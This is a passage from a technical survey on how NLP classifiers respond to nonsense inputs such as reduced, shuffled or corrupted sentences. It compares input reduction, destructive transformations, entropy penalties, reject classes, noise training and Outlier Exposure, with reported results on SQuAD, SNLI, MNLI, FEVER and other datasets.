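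Feng and colleagues took 50 reduced SNLI inputs for each label and gave them to a model with a different design, which predicted the same label 81.3% of the time. The fragments are therefore unlikely to exploit a quirk of a single network. The researchers also ran input reduction on versions of the SQuAD model saved after each pass through the training data. The earlier versions gave similar results, so overfitting late in training cannot be the whole explanation.

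Input reduction does not always produce nonsense. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) describes its use on models that judge the sentiment towards one aspect named in a text, and most of the reduced inputs it discusses were still meaningful. The procedure there never deleted the words naming the aspect, so every reduced input still showed what the sentiment was about.

### Training on the fragments

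Feng and colleagues then reduced every training example and used the entropy term to fine-tune each model to be uncertain about the resulting fragments. They alternated two batches of real examples with two batches of fragments, and used a separate Adam optimiser for each kind. Adam rescales its updates by the recent size of the gradients. The entropy term's weight λ was only 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA, but using a separate Adam for the fragments cancels most of the effect of a constant factor like λ, so the term probably had more influence than these values suggest.

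| Measure | Dataset | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy on full inputs | SQuAD | 77.4 | 78.0 |
| | SNLI | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| | VQA | 61.6 | 61.5 |
| Average length of fragments in words | SQuAD | 2.27 | 4.97 |
| | SNLI | 1.50 | 2.20 |
| | VQA | 2.30 | 2.87 |
| Human score on fragments | SQuAD | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| | SNLI (mean of three labels) | 47.0 | 48.9 |
| | VQA | 40.6 | 51.9 |

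Accuracy barely changed, and the fragments became longer. Longer fragments are the expected effect of the penalty, because when a model gives the labels nearly equal probabilities, a small change is enough to change the prediction, and reduction stops sooner. The question about Astor's money, which had shrunk to "did", was now reduced only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52 instead of 0.91.

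People's scores improved partly because they find longer questions easier. The comparison with random deletions controls for length, because the researchers made new random versions to match the longer fragments. Workers now preferred the SQuAD fragments to the random versions 62.8% of the time, up from 53.7%. The preference rose by seven to eight percentage points for each SNLI label but barely changed on VQA. The fragments became modestly more sensible on two of the three tasks, although workers were still evenly split on SNLI entailments.

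The most informative result comes from a control in which Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on inputs shortened at random to the same lengths. This neither improved accuracy on full inputs nor lengthened the fragments that input reduction produced. So penalising confidence on short, broken text was not enough, and the gains depended on the choice of negatives. The comparison somewhat favours input reduction, because the same procedure generated both the negatives and the test. The test would not detect whether a model had learned to be less confident on randomly shortened questions.

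These tests all concern interpretability, meaning whether the words a model relies on make sense to people. Feng and colleagues did not test the fine-tuned models on deliberately misleading inputs or on text from a new source, so their results do not show that the models became robust to either.

Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2023) later found smaller and less consistent benefits in *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples for Alleviating Pathology of Language Model*. They tested the entropy method with three types of network on one dataset of news articles and two of film reviews. They measured how much more a model's confidence falls when important words are removed than when unimportant ones are, so a larger gap is better. Compared with ordinary training, the entropy method widened the gap in five of the nine combinations, left it unchanged in two and narrowed it in two. On long film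 reviews, the gap rose from 0.02 to 0.09 for BERT, a pretrained language model, but fell from 0.04 to −0.05 for an older recurrent network, whose accuracy also dropped from 78.1% to 75.7%.

Zhan and colleagues proposed a method that deletes the important words instead. Without "amazing" and "dwarfs", a review such as "Gosling provides an amazing performance that dwarfs everything else in the film" loses the evidence for its label, but BERT's representation of the text barely changed after such deletions. Their training pushes the representation of the damaged text away from the original and towards the boundary between the labels, while keeping the original close to versions that have lost only unimportant words. The gap between the two kinds of deletion reached 0.10 to 0.18 in all nine combinations. Zhan and colleagues treat text without its unimportant words as a positive example, whereas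 Feng and colleagues treat it as a negative. These choices are partly compatible, since Zhan and colleagues deleted at most half of a text and Feng and colleagues continued until almost nothing was left.

### Well-calibrated models accept fragments too

Feng and colleagues blamed the fragments mainly on overconfidence. If that were the whole cause, a well-calibrated model should resist them. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi tested this with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, by deleting tokens (words or pieces of words) from claims in three fact-checking datasets while leaving the evidence intact. COVID-Fact has about 3,300 training claims, each supported or refuted by its evidence. FEVER and VitaminC have well over 100,000 each, and FEVER also has a third label, "not enough information".

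In one example, the evidence links a weakened immune system to a lower risk of severe lung failure in COVID-19 patients. Deleting words reduced a supported claim of this link to "upp moderate respiratory .", and the model's confidence was still 0.999. The refuted version, which has "higher" instead of "lower", was reduced to "is associated", and the model's confidence was still 0.904.

How far a claim could shrink depended on its label. On COVID-Fact, supported claims shrank from an average of 19.7 tokens to 11.9, while refuted claims shrank from 20.5 to 3.1. On FEVER, supported and refuted claims both ended at 4.9 tokens, and "not enough information" claims at 1.9. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi suspect that the datasets cause this, because dataset creators usually start with true claims and alter them to produce the other labels, which leaves clues to the label. Another, simpler reason may be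 that "not enough information" is a sensible verdict on a two-token claim, so the model's answer in those cases is arguably right.

On FEVER and VitaminC, ordinary training already gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.4% and 4.0%. Most predictions had confidence above 0.95, where the models were slightly underconfident. Even so, deleting the words the model ignored shortened claims from about 11 tokens to averages of 4.1 and 2.4. The table compares ordinary training, training with an entropy reward on full claims, and training with the same reward on reduced claims.

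| Training | COVID-Fact: ECE, fragment length | FEVER: ECE, fragment length | VitaminC: ECE, fragment length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.2%, 5.8 tokens | 2.4%, 4.1 tokens | 4.0%, 2.4 tokens |
| Reward on full claims | 7.3%, 4.7 tokens | 1.5%, 3.7 tokens | 2.6%, 2.3 tokens |
| Reward on reduced claims | 13.5%, 6.2 tokens | 2.1%, 6.8 tokens | 4.1%, 4.2 tokens |

Better calibration on full claims did not lengthen the fragments. On all three datasets they became slightly shorter.

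On FEVER, the model with ordinary training remained confident on average after input reduction. The method requires only that the top label stay the same, so a calibrated model could have kept its answer while its confidence collapsed. On the reduced claims, accuracy was 96.2% and ECE was 6.3%. Mean confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so it was at least 89.9%.

These results are strong evidence that overconfidence on real claims is not the only cause. They do not rule out a narrower version of Feng and colleagues' explanation, that a model never learns to lower its confidence on inputs that should get no label. ECE on real claims does not measure that ability.

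On COVID-Fact, rewarding entropy on the fragments instead of on full claims lost most of the improvement in calibration, but the fragments kept the decisive word more often. Each refuted claim in this dataset differs from a true one in a single word, such as "higher" for "lower", so the researchers could check automatically whether that word survived. Among correctly classified claims, it survived in 60.1% of cases with the reward on fragments, 49.5% with ordinary training and 38.0% with the reward on full claims. Length hardly explains the advantage over ordinary training, since the fragments were only 0.4 tokens longer.

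The benefit depended on the loss. With the confidence loss on fragments, only 44.7% kept the decisive word, but calibration error was 7.4%, about as low as with the reward on full claims. Combining the entropy term and the confidence loss gave the longest fragments, averaging 7.2 tokens, but only 36.5% of them kept the decisive word. Longer fragments are therefore not always more meaningful, which weakens conclusions based on length alone. The test set was also small, so the improvement from 49.5% to 60.1% amounts to 34 more claims out of about 330.

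### Evidence in the fragments

Kruengkrai and Yamagishi trained models only on reduced claims, and these models still learned the task on FEVER, COVID-Fact and VitaminC, so the fragments must contain some evidence about the label. The table compares them with models trained on full claims and models trained on equally short strings of random tokens. In each column, the training and test claims are of the same kind.

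| Dataset | Full claims | Reduced claims | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-Fact | 82.7% | 81.4% | 74.8% |
| FEVER | 96.2% | 94.1% | 79.4% |
| VitaminC | 94.2% | 90.7% | 72.2% |

Accuracy was only one to four percentage points lower on the reduced claims than on the full claims. The fragments look like nonsense to people, but they contain patterns that predict the label.

The experiment follows an earlier one on images in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, which kept only the 5% of pixels that mattered most to a classifier of small colour photographs in ten categories. A new network trained on these reduced images reached 95.0% accuracy on other reduced images, compared with 95.2% for a network that used whole images and 51.3% for one that used a random 5% of the pixels. Four people classified the reduced images correctly 19.2% of the time, compared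 with the 10% expected from guessing.

A trained model selected the surviving words or pixels, and its selection may reveal the label. Input reduction stops just before the predicted label would change, so a fragment's length depends on that label. On COVID-Fact, a classifier could separate many supported claims from refuted ones just by counting tokens. The random-token claims had the same lengths as the reduced claims, which may be why models trained on random tokens did so well. Length therefore cannot explain the additional accuracy on reduced claims, but the first model's choice of which words to keep could explain part of it.

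The image experiments suggest that this concern is real. One network classified its own remnants with 94.8% accuracy, but a second network of the same design, trained on whole images, got only 25.8% of them right. It was mainly networks trained on remnants that could classify them accurately. Text seems to be different, since a second model gave the SNLI fragments the same label 81.3% of the time although it had never trained on fragments.

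At least some of this nonsense carries real statistical evidence about the label, though the size of the effect is uncertain. In the fact-checking data, a claim that epistemology has nothing to do with the rationality of belief shrank to "nothing do", and the model still classified it as refuted with a confidence of 0.946. "Nothing" is probably a clue to the label in this kind of dataset, as "nobody" is in inference data. The claim "Aristotle tutored Alexander the Great" shrank to "otle tut", pieces of two words that match the evidence text.

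Fragments like "nothing do" overlap with real inputs, so penalising confidence on them may also lower the model's confidence on full claims that contain "nothing". The model may instead learn to require more context for a prediction, as the COVID-Fact results suggest, since decisive words survive deletion more often there with the penalty. If "nothing" predicts a refuted claim only because of how people wrote the dataset, even lower confidence could be useful on text from other sources.

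### Keeping the label instead

A developer who regards fragments as evidence could do the opposite and train the model to classify them. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) describes a method that adds a damaged copy of every example to each training batch. Each copy keeps a random 5% to 50% of the tokens and has the original label. The aim is to include fragments in the training data so that deleting words measures their importance more fairly. The method made the models much more robust to missing words. But it also trains them to give confident labels to some fragments that no longer support one, which is the behaviour that Feng and colleagues wanted to remove.

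Random deletion with unchanged labels can still make image classifiers rely on more of the picture. In the experiments with pixel remnants, the researchers randomly blanked 20% of the pixels during both training and testing. The networks then needed more of an image to classify it confidently. One network's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.2% on clean images but rose from 75.1% to 80.4% on corrupted ones. Averaging several networks also increased how much of the image was needed, since the others rarely gave a confident classification for a remnant that one network classified confidently.

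Developers often delete text from prompts to large language models to reduce computation. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) reports that removing the least important 20% of a prompt preserved the performance of most models on four tasks. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) kept shortening a worked example inside a prompt as long as the output on two test questions stayed the same. They could remove an average of 65.3% of the example's characters across six models. This removed ordinary prose and left mostly labels and logical expressions. The unchanged output in this study doesn't indicate a fault, because the question stayed intact and the example only demonstrated a format.

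*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) reports a harder test, in which the question is deleted and the model receives only the answer options. All 12 language models tested scored well above chance, and the best reached 55.7% on a school science test. The researchers then read 180 of the models' written explanations. Some relied on superficial clues, such as picking the "messiest" number, but many recalled relevant facts, ruled out false options or tried to reconstruct the missing question. When a model tried to reconstruct the question and answered correctly, its version matched the original in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered incorrectly. The explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and the models may have seen some of the questions in training. Still, a correct answer to an incomplete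 input can come from sensible inference as well as from a shortcut.

A single remaining word can also be enough to suggest the answer. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that a model answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a string with the same grammatical pattern as "Where is Paris located?". They suspect that the model had learned to associate the pattern with questions about countries, but "Paris" alone also suggests France. When they trained three models on artificial sentences with fixed patterns, accuracy was 92% to 94% on the original wording but only 13% to 24% when they kept the name and filled the rest of the pattern with random words.

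## What happens when the nonsense is made by scrambling or corrupting sentences?

Developers can also make nonsense by corrupting a sentence with a fixed rule, such as sorting its words alphabetically. Gupta and colleagues collected nine such rules and called them destructive transformations. Let f be the function that gives every valid input x its true label. A transformation π is destructive if f(π(x)) is undefined, meaning that none of the task's labels applies to the altered input.

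In natural language inference, Gupta and colleagues argue that "neutral" is the wrong label for a scrambled hypothesis, even though such a hypothesis neither follows from the premise nor contradicts it. They take "neutral" to describe a sentence unrelated to the premise, and they don't consider a scrambled hypothesis a sentence.

### The nine transformations

| Family | Name | What it does |
|---|---|---|
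| Word order | Sort | Puts the words in alphabetical order |
| | Reverse | Reverses the order of the words |
| | Shuffle | Shuffles until no two neighbouring words from the original are still next to each other |
| | CopySort | Replaces one of two texts with an alphabetically sorted copy of the other |
| Word importance | Drop | Deletes the less important half of the words |
| | Repeat | Replaces that half with copies of one of the most important words |
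| | Replace | Replaces that half with random words |
| | CopyOne | Replaces one of two texts with the most important word of the other |
| Statistical | PBSMT | Writes a new text out of phrases typical of one label |

The second family scores importance with the same gradient formula as input reduction. Because it works on tokens, it can also split words.

One hypothesis in MNLI, an inference dataset, describes a continuous cycle with no clear beginning or end. Shuffle turned it into a string that starts ", beginning end no there clear", and a RoBERTa classifier still predicted "entailment" with probability 0.996, compared with 0.995 for the intact sentence. Drop reduced a review that called a film "a by-the-numbers effort" to "a–n won do to franchise", and the classifier still labelled it negative with probability 0.9996.

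Phrase-based statistical machine translation (PBSMT) is an older technology that builds its output from phrases that often occur together in its training data. Gupta and colleagues trained a separate PBSMT system for each label. The entailment system, for example, learned to "translate" premises into hypotheses from entailment pairs alone. With so little data, its output was ungrammatical, but it used phrases common under that label. For a premise about internal controls, it produced "The relationship of this is not a thing in the beginning", which RoBERTa classified as entailment with a probability of 0.95.

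To check that the transformed sentences were meaningless, the researchers showed crowd workers 900 of them and 900 untouched sentences. The workers called 94% to 96% of the reordered sentences incomprehensible, and all of those from Repeat and CopyOne, but only 86% of those from Drop and 80% of those from PBSMT. They also called 8% of the untouched sentences incomprehensible. About a fifth of the PBSMT sentences made some sense to the workers, so using PBSMT sentences as negative examples would train a model to make uncertain predictions on some meaningful text.

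### How models and people responded

Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on five datasets: MNLI and SNLI for inference, QQP and MRPC for recognising paraphrases, and SST-2 for the sentiment of film reviews. They then measured agreement, the share of inputs whose predicted label stays the same after a transformation. For tasks with two texts, they altered only one.

On MNLI, the model's answers agreed with the original labels 82.4% of the time on average when the transformation destroyed the word order. This average includes CopySort, for which the researchers counted how often the model answered "entailment" (90.5%), because comparing its answers with the original labels would be pointless. Agreement was 77% to 79% for the three plain reorderings, 69% for Drop, 63% for Replace, 57% for PBSMT and 50% for Repeat, where random answers would give 33%. Average confidence over all nine transformations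 was 95%, only slightly below the 98% on intact inputs.

Other models gave similar results. Average agreement on MNLI ranged from 67% to 76% across eleven models, including BERT and two recurrent networks, which read words one after another. The large version of RoBERTa had slightly higher agreement than the small one (73.5% against 71.7%), so the larger model did no better.

People found the task much harder. Crowd workers who tried to reconstruct 450 damaged MNLI items chose the correct label for 35% of them, compared with 77% for intact items. On film reviews the figures were 49% and 83%. These averages cover all nine transformations, including single-word hypotheses, so they do not show how well people handle sentences that are only out of order.

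Better calibration barely changed the model's answers. Focal loss, which discourages overconfidence on examples the model already gets right, reduced the expected calibration error on MNLI from 0.11 to 0.05, but agreement on the word-order family fell only from 82.4% to 80.4%. Temperature scaling cannot change the top label, yet agreement with it was 81.5%, so differences of about a point probably mean little.

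But as with input reduction, the model's confidence may drop even when the label stays the same. A better test is whether confidence separates scrambled sentences from valid ones.

### Three remedies compared

The simplest remedy requires no negative examples in training. Gupta and colleagues calibrated the model's probabilities with temperature scaling and rejected every input for which the model's confidence was below a threshold. They chose the threshold that rejected the most invalid inputs while keeping accuracy on valid inputs within three percentage points of the original.

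For the other two remedies, they took half of the training examples and applied all nine transformations to each. They then trained one model with the entropy term and a threshold, and another with a reject class. In the table, the first number is accuracy on valid inputs and the second is the share of invalid inputs caught, both in per cent.

| Dataset | Threshold alone | Entropy term and threshold | Reject class |
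|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.4 / 58.0 | 86.1 / 89.2 | 85.4 / 97.1 |
| SNLI | 88.0 / 54.7 | 89.7 / 93.5 | 90.9 / 98.4 |
| QQP | 90.3 / 29.2 | 90.3 / 88.7 | 90.1 / 95.2 |
| MRPC | 89.5 / 36.8 | 88.2 / 99.4 | 88.7 / 99.8 |
| SST-2 | 90.4 / 35.8 | 92.7 / 95.4 | 92.8 / 96.4 |

The threshold alone missed 42% to 71% of the invalid inputs because the model was almost as confident on nonsense as on real text, so calibration did not solve the problem. The reject class caught the most nonsense on every dataset. On valid inputs, it was more accurate than the entropy method on three datasets and less accurate on two, always by less than 1.3 points.

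The reject class may do better partly because it provides a stronger training signal. The entropy term weakens on near-certain predictions, and its weight λ was only 0.1 because larger values tended to reduce accuracy on valid inputs. In the reject-class model, each negative example counted as much as a real one.

When the training data contained too many negatives from the word-importance family, the model sometimes stopped learning and predicted the same class for every input. Using fewer of these negatives solved the problem.

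All these detection rates were measured on the nine transformations used in training. They show that a model can learn to detect familiar kinds of corruption, but they don't show whether it would detect a new kind.

### From one kind of damage to another

Gupta and colleagues tested this by training models with a reject class, each on a single transformation. Each row of the table shows one model, and the columns give the percentage of invalid inputs it caught from four of the transformations.

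| Trained on | Shuffle | Repeat | Drop | PBSMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | 99.6 | 81.0 | 32.9 | 52.3 |
| Repeat | 78.9 | 99.9 | 33.0 | 58.3 |
| Drop | 94.4 | 98.7 | 94.8 | 42.0 |
| PBSMT | 21.3 | 65.2 | 58.6 | 98.6 |

A model trained on any one of the plain reorderings (Sort, Reverse or Shuffle) detected at least 98% of the inputs from the other two. Transfer between families was much less reliable. In the most extreme case, a model trained on CopySort detected about 1% of the inputs from Replace and Drop and almost none from PBSMT. A later study of question answering also found poor transfer.

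Drop stands out because a model trained on it caught 87% of inputs from the other eight transformations on average, while among models trained on those eight, only the PBSMT model caught more than a third of the Drop inputs. Drop leaves the remaining words in their original order, so its output is probably closer to real text than a shuffled sentence is. This would match the image experiments of Dhamija and colleagues, in which negatives resembling the real data protected against distant ones but not the other way round.

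PBSMT fits this pattern less well. People understood its output more often than that of any other transformation, yet a model trained on it caught only 21% of shuffled sentences. Its output contains false statements and odd phrases in a roughly natural order, so a model can learn to detect it without relying much on word order.

### Shuffling each sentence a hundred times

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, studied word order in more detail. They took inference examples, shuffled both the premise and the hypothesis so that no word stayed in its place, and produced 100 shuffled versions of each example. If aᵢ is the share of versions of example i to which the model gives the correct label, then permutation acceptance at a threshold x is

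Ω_x = the share of examples for which aᵢ is greater than x

The maximum acceptance score, Ω_max, is the share of examples for which at least one of 100 shuffled versions receives the correct label. RoBERTa-large labelled 90.6% of intact MNLI examples correctly, but its Ω_max was 98.7%. Even for most of the examples the model originally got wrong, some shuffled version led to the right answer.

This score is less alarming than it sounds, because a model that guessed at random among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts, so its Ω_max would also be close to 100%. A better measure is the average of aᵢ over examples that the model originally classified correctly. For RoBERTa, this was 70.7%, more than twice what guessing would give. A pure bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, would score 100%. RoBERTa was therefore somewhat sensitive to word order,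 but it usually kept the correct label.

RoBERTa's acceptance was higher when a shuffled sentence preserved more of the original pairs of adjacent words, but it was still 66% for sentences that preserved the fewest, so these pairs do not fully explain the result. Acceptance was also higher when the words around each word had the parts of speech that usually surround it in training. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the model may partly reconstruct the sentence from what it learned about each word's usual neighbours. They found similar acceptance scores on a Chinese inference dataset.

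They also gave 200 shuffled examples to two experts in natural language inference. One chose the correct label for 58% of them and the other for 38%. The researchers had selected only examples that RoBERTa classified correctly, so its perfect score on them doesn't measure how much better it is than the experts. The 58% still suggests that a patient expert can extract some meaning from shuffled sentences.

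Sinha and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa with an entropy reward on one shuffled version of each training example. (Their printed objective, like that of Gupta and colleagues, has a sign error. Both terms have the wrong sign for minimisation, so it would be correct if maximised.) On MNLI, Ω_max fell from 0.984 to 0.328, while accuracy on intact examples went from 0.905 to 0.908. On the three parts of ANLI, a harder inference dataset, accuracy rose by 1.4 points on one and fell by 1.3 and 2.5 points on the others.

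A model would score close to one third if it gave almost every shuffled input the same label, since that label is correct for about a third of the data. A score of 0.328 therefore does not mean that the model still recognised a third of the examples. Random guessing would have kept its Ω_max near 1. Entropy training could easily lead a model to repeat one label, because when the probabilities are nearly equal, a tiny constant bias is enough to decide which is highest. Sinha and colleagues see room for improvement because no score came close to zero, but a model that must choose a label could reach zero only by choosing a wrong one every time.

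### Adding noise to real sentences

Both studies tested their models on scrambled text. In *NoiER*, Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021) asked whether training on damaged sentences would help a classifier recognise real text from a different source. In their view, a useful noisy sentence should somewhat resemble the real training sentences but must still count as out-of-distribution.

Their recipe picks one of three kinds of noise at random for each training sentence. Deletion removes each word with a certain probability, permutation shuffles a certain share of the words, and replacement swaps some words for random strings such as "0MUFHF". If the sentence comes out unchanged, the procedure tries again. The training loss then adds a penalty for the distance between the model's probabilities p on the noisy sentence and equal probabilities u. The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares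 both with their average m:

JSD(p, u) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(u‖m), where m = (p + u)/2

Like the entropy term, this penalty weakens when a prediction is almost certain. For the output (0.999, 0.0005, 0.0005), it pushes the top score down less than half as strongly as the entropy term does. This weakness probably mattered less here because Jang and Lukasiewicz applied the penalty throughout fine-tuning instead of adding it to a finished classifier.

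They trained classifiers on news headlines (AG's News), on the titles of real and fake news articles, and on tweets about COVID-19. The foreign text was the tweets for the two news classifiers, and the headlines and titles for the tweet classifier. The table shows AUROC for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

| Training data | Average length | No noise | All three kinds | Best kind alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
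| News headlines | 10 tokens | 77.0% | 82.1% | 92.9% (replacement) |
| Real and fake news titles | 17 tokens | 59.9% | 76.6% | 80.2% (replacement) |
| COVID-19 tweets | 42 tokens | 41.6% | 88.9% | 92.6% (deletion) |

Without noise, the tweet classifier did worse than guessing, meaning it was usually more confident on news headlines than on tweets. With all three kinds of noise, detection improved on every dataset and for all five pretrained models, while classification scores fell by about 1% on average. Rewarding entropy on the unaltered real sentences had no such effect, giving AUROCs of 72.3%, 59.6% and 44.3% on the three datasets.

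The type of noise mattered a great deal, which Jang and Lukasiewicz attribute to sentence length. Deleting a word from a short headline often leaves a valid headline, as when "HP shares tumble on profit news" became "HP shares tumble profit news". Such sentences break the second condition, and training on deletions or permutations alone made detection on the headline dataset worse than using no noise. Long tweets need more corruption, and the best settings deleted 40% of the words in a tweet but only 5% in a headline.

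Another possible explanation is that the best noise happened to resemble the foreign text in the test. Deleting many words from a tweet leaves a short, clipped text, rather like a headline, and random strings may look a little like the unusual spellings and names in tweets. Jang and Lukasiewicz also chose the amount of noise using a measure that compares real sentences with foreign ones. The reported results therefore depend on having foreign text for tuning, although the method needs none for training.

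### How much of the answer is in the words?

All of this work assumes that scrambling a sentence destroys the evidence for its label, but some of the results suggest otherwise. Gupta and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on shuffled examples and tested it on intact ones. The model reached 84.6% on MNLI, compared with 87.3% after normal training, and 92.0% on film reviews, compared with 94.0%. They concluded that the models use the wrong kind of evidence. But the experiment also shows that the words alone carry most of the information these tasks require. For example, a film review that contains "awful" and "boring" is probably negative whatever order its words are in.

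*Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) measured how much information remains in a sentence after its words are scrambled. The study used BERT models trained on GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks that includes MNLI and SST-2. It scrambled the test sentences, used GPT-2, a small language model, to search for the most probable order of the words, and gave the result to BERT.

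| Task | Original order | Random order | Order inferred from the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 83.7% | 65.5% | 79.4% |
| QNLI (inference) | 90.7% | 74.8% | 86.4% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 91.9% | 80.7% | 86.0% |

The search received only the unordered words, so a system without access to word order can reach about 95% of BERT's accuracy on inference. BERT by itself recovered only part of the information in those words, as its scores on randomly ordered text show. The main exception was CoLA, the task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, where BERT's score on randomly ordered text fell almost to zero.

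*Out of Order* (2020) reached a similar conclusion with a simpler method. It estimates that models can predict at least 65% of the correct labels on five GLUE tasks when all the words in one sentence are shuffled.

It was therefore partly reasonable for a model to give a scrambled sentence its original label. A calibrated system that gets 79% of MNLI examples right from the words alone would have an average confidence of roughly 79% on scrambled examples. RoBERTa's 95% was too high, but the 33% that entropy regularisation aims for is too low. A reject class avoids this problem because "invalid" can mean that the input is not a proper sentence, without implying that its words contain no evidence.

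In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) found that many language tasks outside GLUE require word order. They also found that models pretrained on shuffled text still learn something about the original order, partly because earlier experiments shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, which left the pieces of each word in sequence. Good results after training on shuffled text therefore don't prove that a model ignores order.

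### Word order in newer models

Recent language models clearly distinguish a sentence from a scrambled version of it. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares how different models represent the same sentences internally. The similarity score was 0.47 when both models were given the intact sentence, 0.44 when one received a paraphrase, and 0.22 when one received the words in scrambled order. In the first layer, scrambled sentences matched the originals almost as well as intact ones did, but the gap widened in deeper layers. Early layers therefore seem to represent mainly which words are present, while later ones depend more on how the words fit together. A classifier built on such a model should have the information to recognise scrambled sentences, though the experiment did not test how confident the classifier would be.

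Language models may still be only partly sensitive to meaning that depends on word order. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) reports that the internal representations of models including GPT-2 and Llama 2 reflect who acted on whom less strongly than human judgements of similarity do. Both models are old, so this may no longer hold for the strongest ones.

Even recent models can often do without word order when the words contain the answer. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, had three reasoning models work through problems, shuffled all the words of the written reasoning, and asked each model to state the answer immediately. On mathematics competition problems, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 90% with shuffled reasoning and 89% with the original. OLMo-3.1 scored 78% in both cases, and GPT-OSS fell from 91% to 62%. Without any reasoning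 text, no model scored above 4%. On programming problems, where the answer is a long ordered text, shuffling reduced DeepSeek's score from 63% to 27% and OLMo's from 56% to below 1%. The question stayed intact throughout and the reasoning usually contained the answer, so these models were finding an answer in scrambled text rather than interpreting a meaningless question.

A language model can identify the rough meaning of a scrambled expression without being able to restore its order. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, Kang, He and colleagues (2026) scrambled 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each of which has only one correct order. Twelve models restored between 12% and 31% of them when answering directly, though they often explained the meaning correctly. Writing out their reasoning first helped most models, and DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 20% to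 62%.

Strong models have been able to undo severe scrambling of ordinary text for some time. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) reports that GPT-4 removed 95% of the differences between completely scrambled sentences and their originals, and could answer questions about scrambled passages almost as well as about intact ones. If a model can restore a scrambled hypothesis, a confident label may be justified even though most people would call the input gibberish.

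The result depends on whether the words allow only one sensible order. *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026) notes that a phrase such as "residential steak" can be meaningless because it has too many possible interpretations. Scrambled sentences can have the same problem. Whitammer and colleagues point out that "The scared mouse chased the hungry cat" and "The hungry cat chased the scared mouse" contain the same words. If a premise says that the cat chased the mouse, a scrambled hypothesis made of these words could be an entailment or a contradiction, and even a model that reconstructs sentences perfectly should be unsure which.

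## Can negative examples be real or fluent text?

Developers can also use well-written text as negative examples, as long as none of the task's labels apply to it. *Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems* (Zheng, Chen and Huang, 2019) gives the example of a user who says "Turn on the Bluetooth please" to the voice assistant on a phone without Bluetooth. The request makes sense, but the assistant has no matching command. Such inputs are hard to detect because many valid commands have the form "Turn on … please", and a classifier may confidently choose one of them.

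For a film review classifier, an encyclopedia sentence is in one respect a cleaner negative example than a scrambled review, because it contains no opinion of a film, whatever the order of its words. But it also differs from a review in topic, vocabulary and style, and a classifier can learn to detect those differences instead of the absence of evidence for a label.

### Outlier Exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, took their negatives from existing collections of text and images. They fine-tuned a trained classifier on its own labelled data and on a large, varied set of unrelated examples, applying the confidence loss to the unrelated examples. They tested it on outliers from sources they had not used for training or tuning.

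They tested three text classifiers. One sorted about 20,000 posts from the 20 Newsgroups collection by newsgroup, one sorted questions from the TREC dataset into 50 types, and one judged sentences from film reviews (SST) as positive or negative. Each was a small recurrent network that was trained for five passes through its labelled data, then for two more with the negatives added and λ set to 1. The negatives were single sentences from WikiText-2, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, with low-quality sentences removed by simple filters.

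The test outliers came from ten sources: SNLI hypotheses, image captions, sentences from a translation benchmark, IMDB film reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews, web answers, emails, newsgroup posts, product reviews and blogs. In the table, the false alarm rate is the share of valid inputs that the detector rejects when its threshold is set to catch 90% of the outliers.

| Classifier | AUROC before | AUROC after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
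|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 82.7% | 97.7% | 42.4% | 4.9% |
| TREC questions | 82.1% | 99.3% | 43.5% | 0.8% |
| SST film reviews | 61.6% | 89.3% | 74.9% | 27.3% |

These are large gains, but some of the improvement on film reviews is of doubtful value, because the labels "positive" and "negative" also apply to IMDB and Yelp reviews. Before Outlier Exposure, the classifier was about as confident on them as on its own data, with AUROCs of about 54%. Afterwards the figures were 86% for IMDB and 93% for Yelp, so the classifier had learned to doubt text that it might have labelled correctly. (These two figures seem to come from a run with books from Project Gutenberg as the negatives, which gave a slightly higher average than Wikipedia.)

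The method also works on language models, which predict the next word or character. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a word-level model to spread its predictions more evenly across words when given Wikipedia text, and its false alarm rate fell from 48.5% to 1.0%. For a character-level model, the rate fell only from 99.0% to 89.4%.

### Choosing the outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues found that good negative examples are realistic and varied. When they used training images with added noise as negatives, the network memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. For a classifier of ten kinds of photograph, detection improved markedly as they increased the number of categories among the negatives from 10 to 30, and hardly at all after that. Quantity mattered less, since 50,000 images from a collection of 80 million worked almost as well as larger samples.

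Processing the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the task's own data significantly improved detection in the text experiments. Without this processing, a network may learn to identify the source from an easy cue. Giving extra weight to the most difficult outliers improved detection on the hardest test images but slightly weakened it on pure noise.

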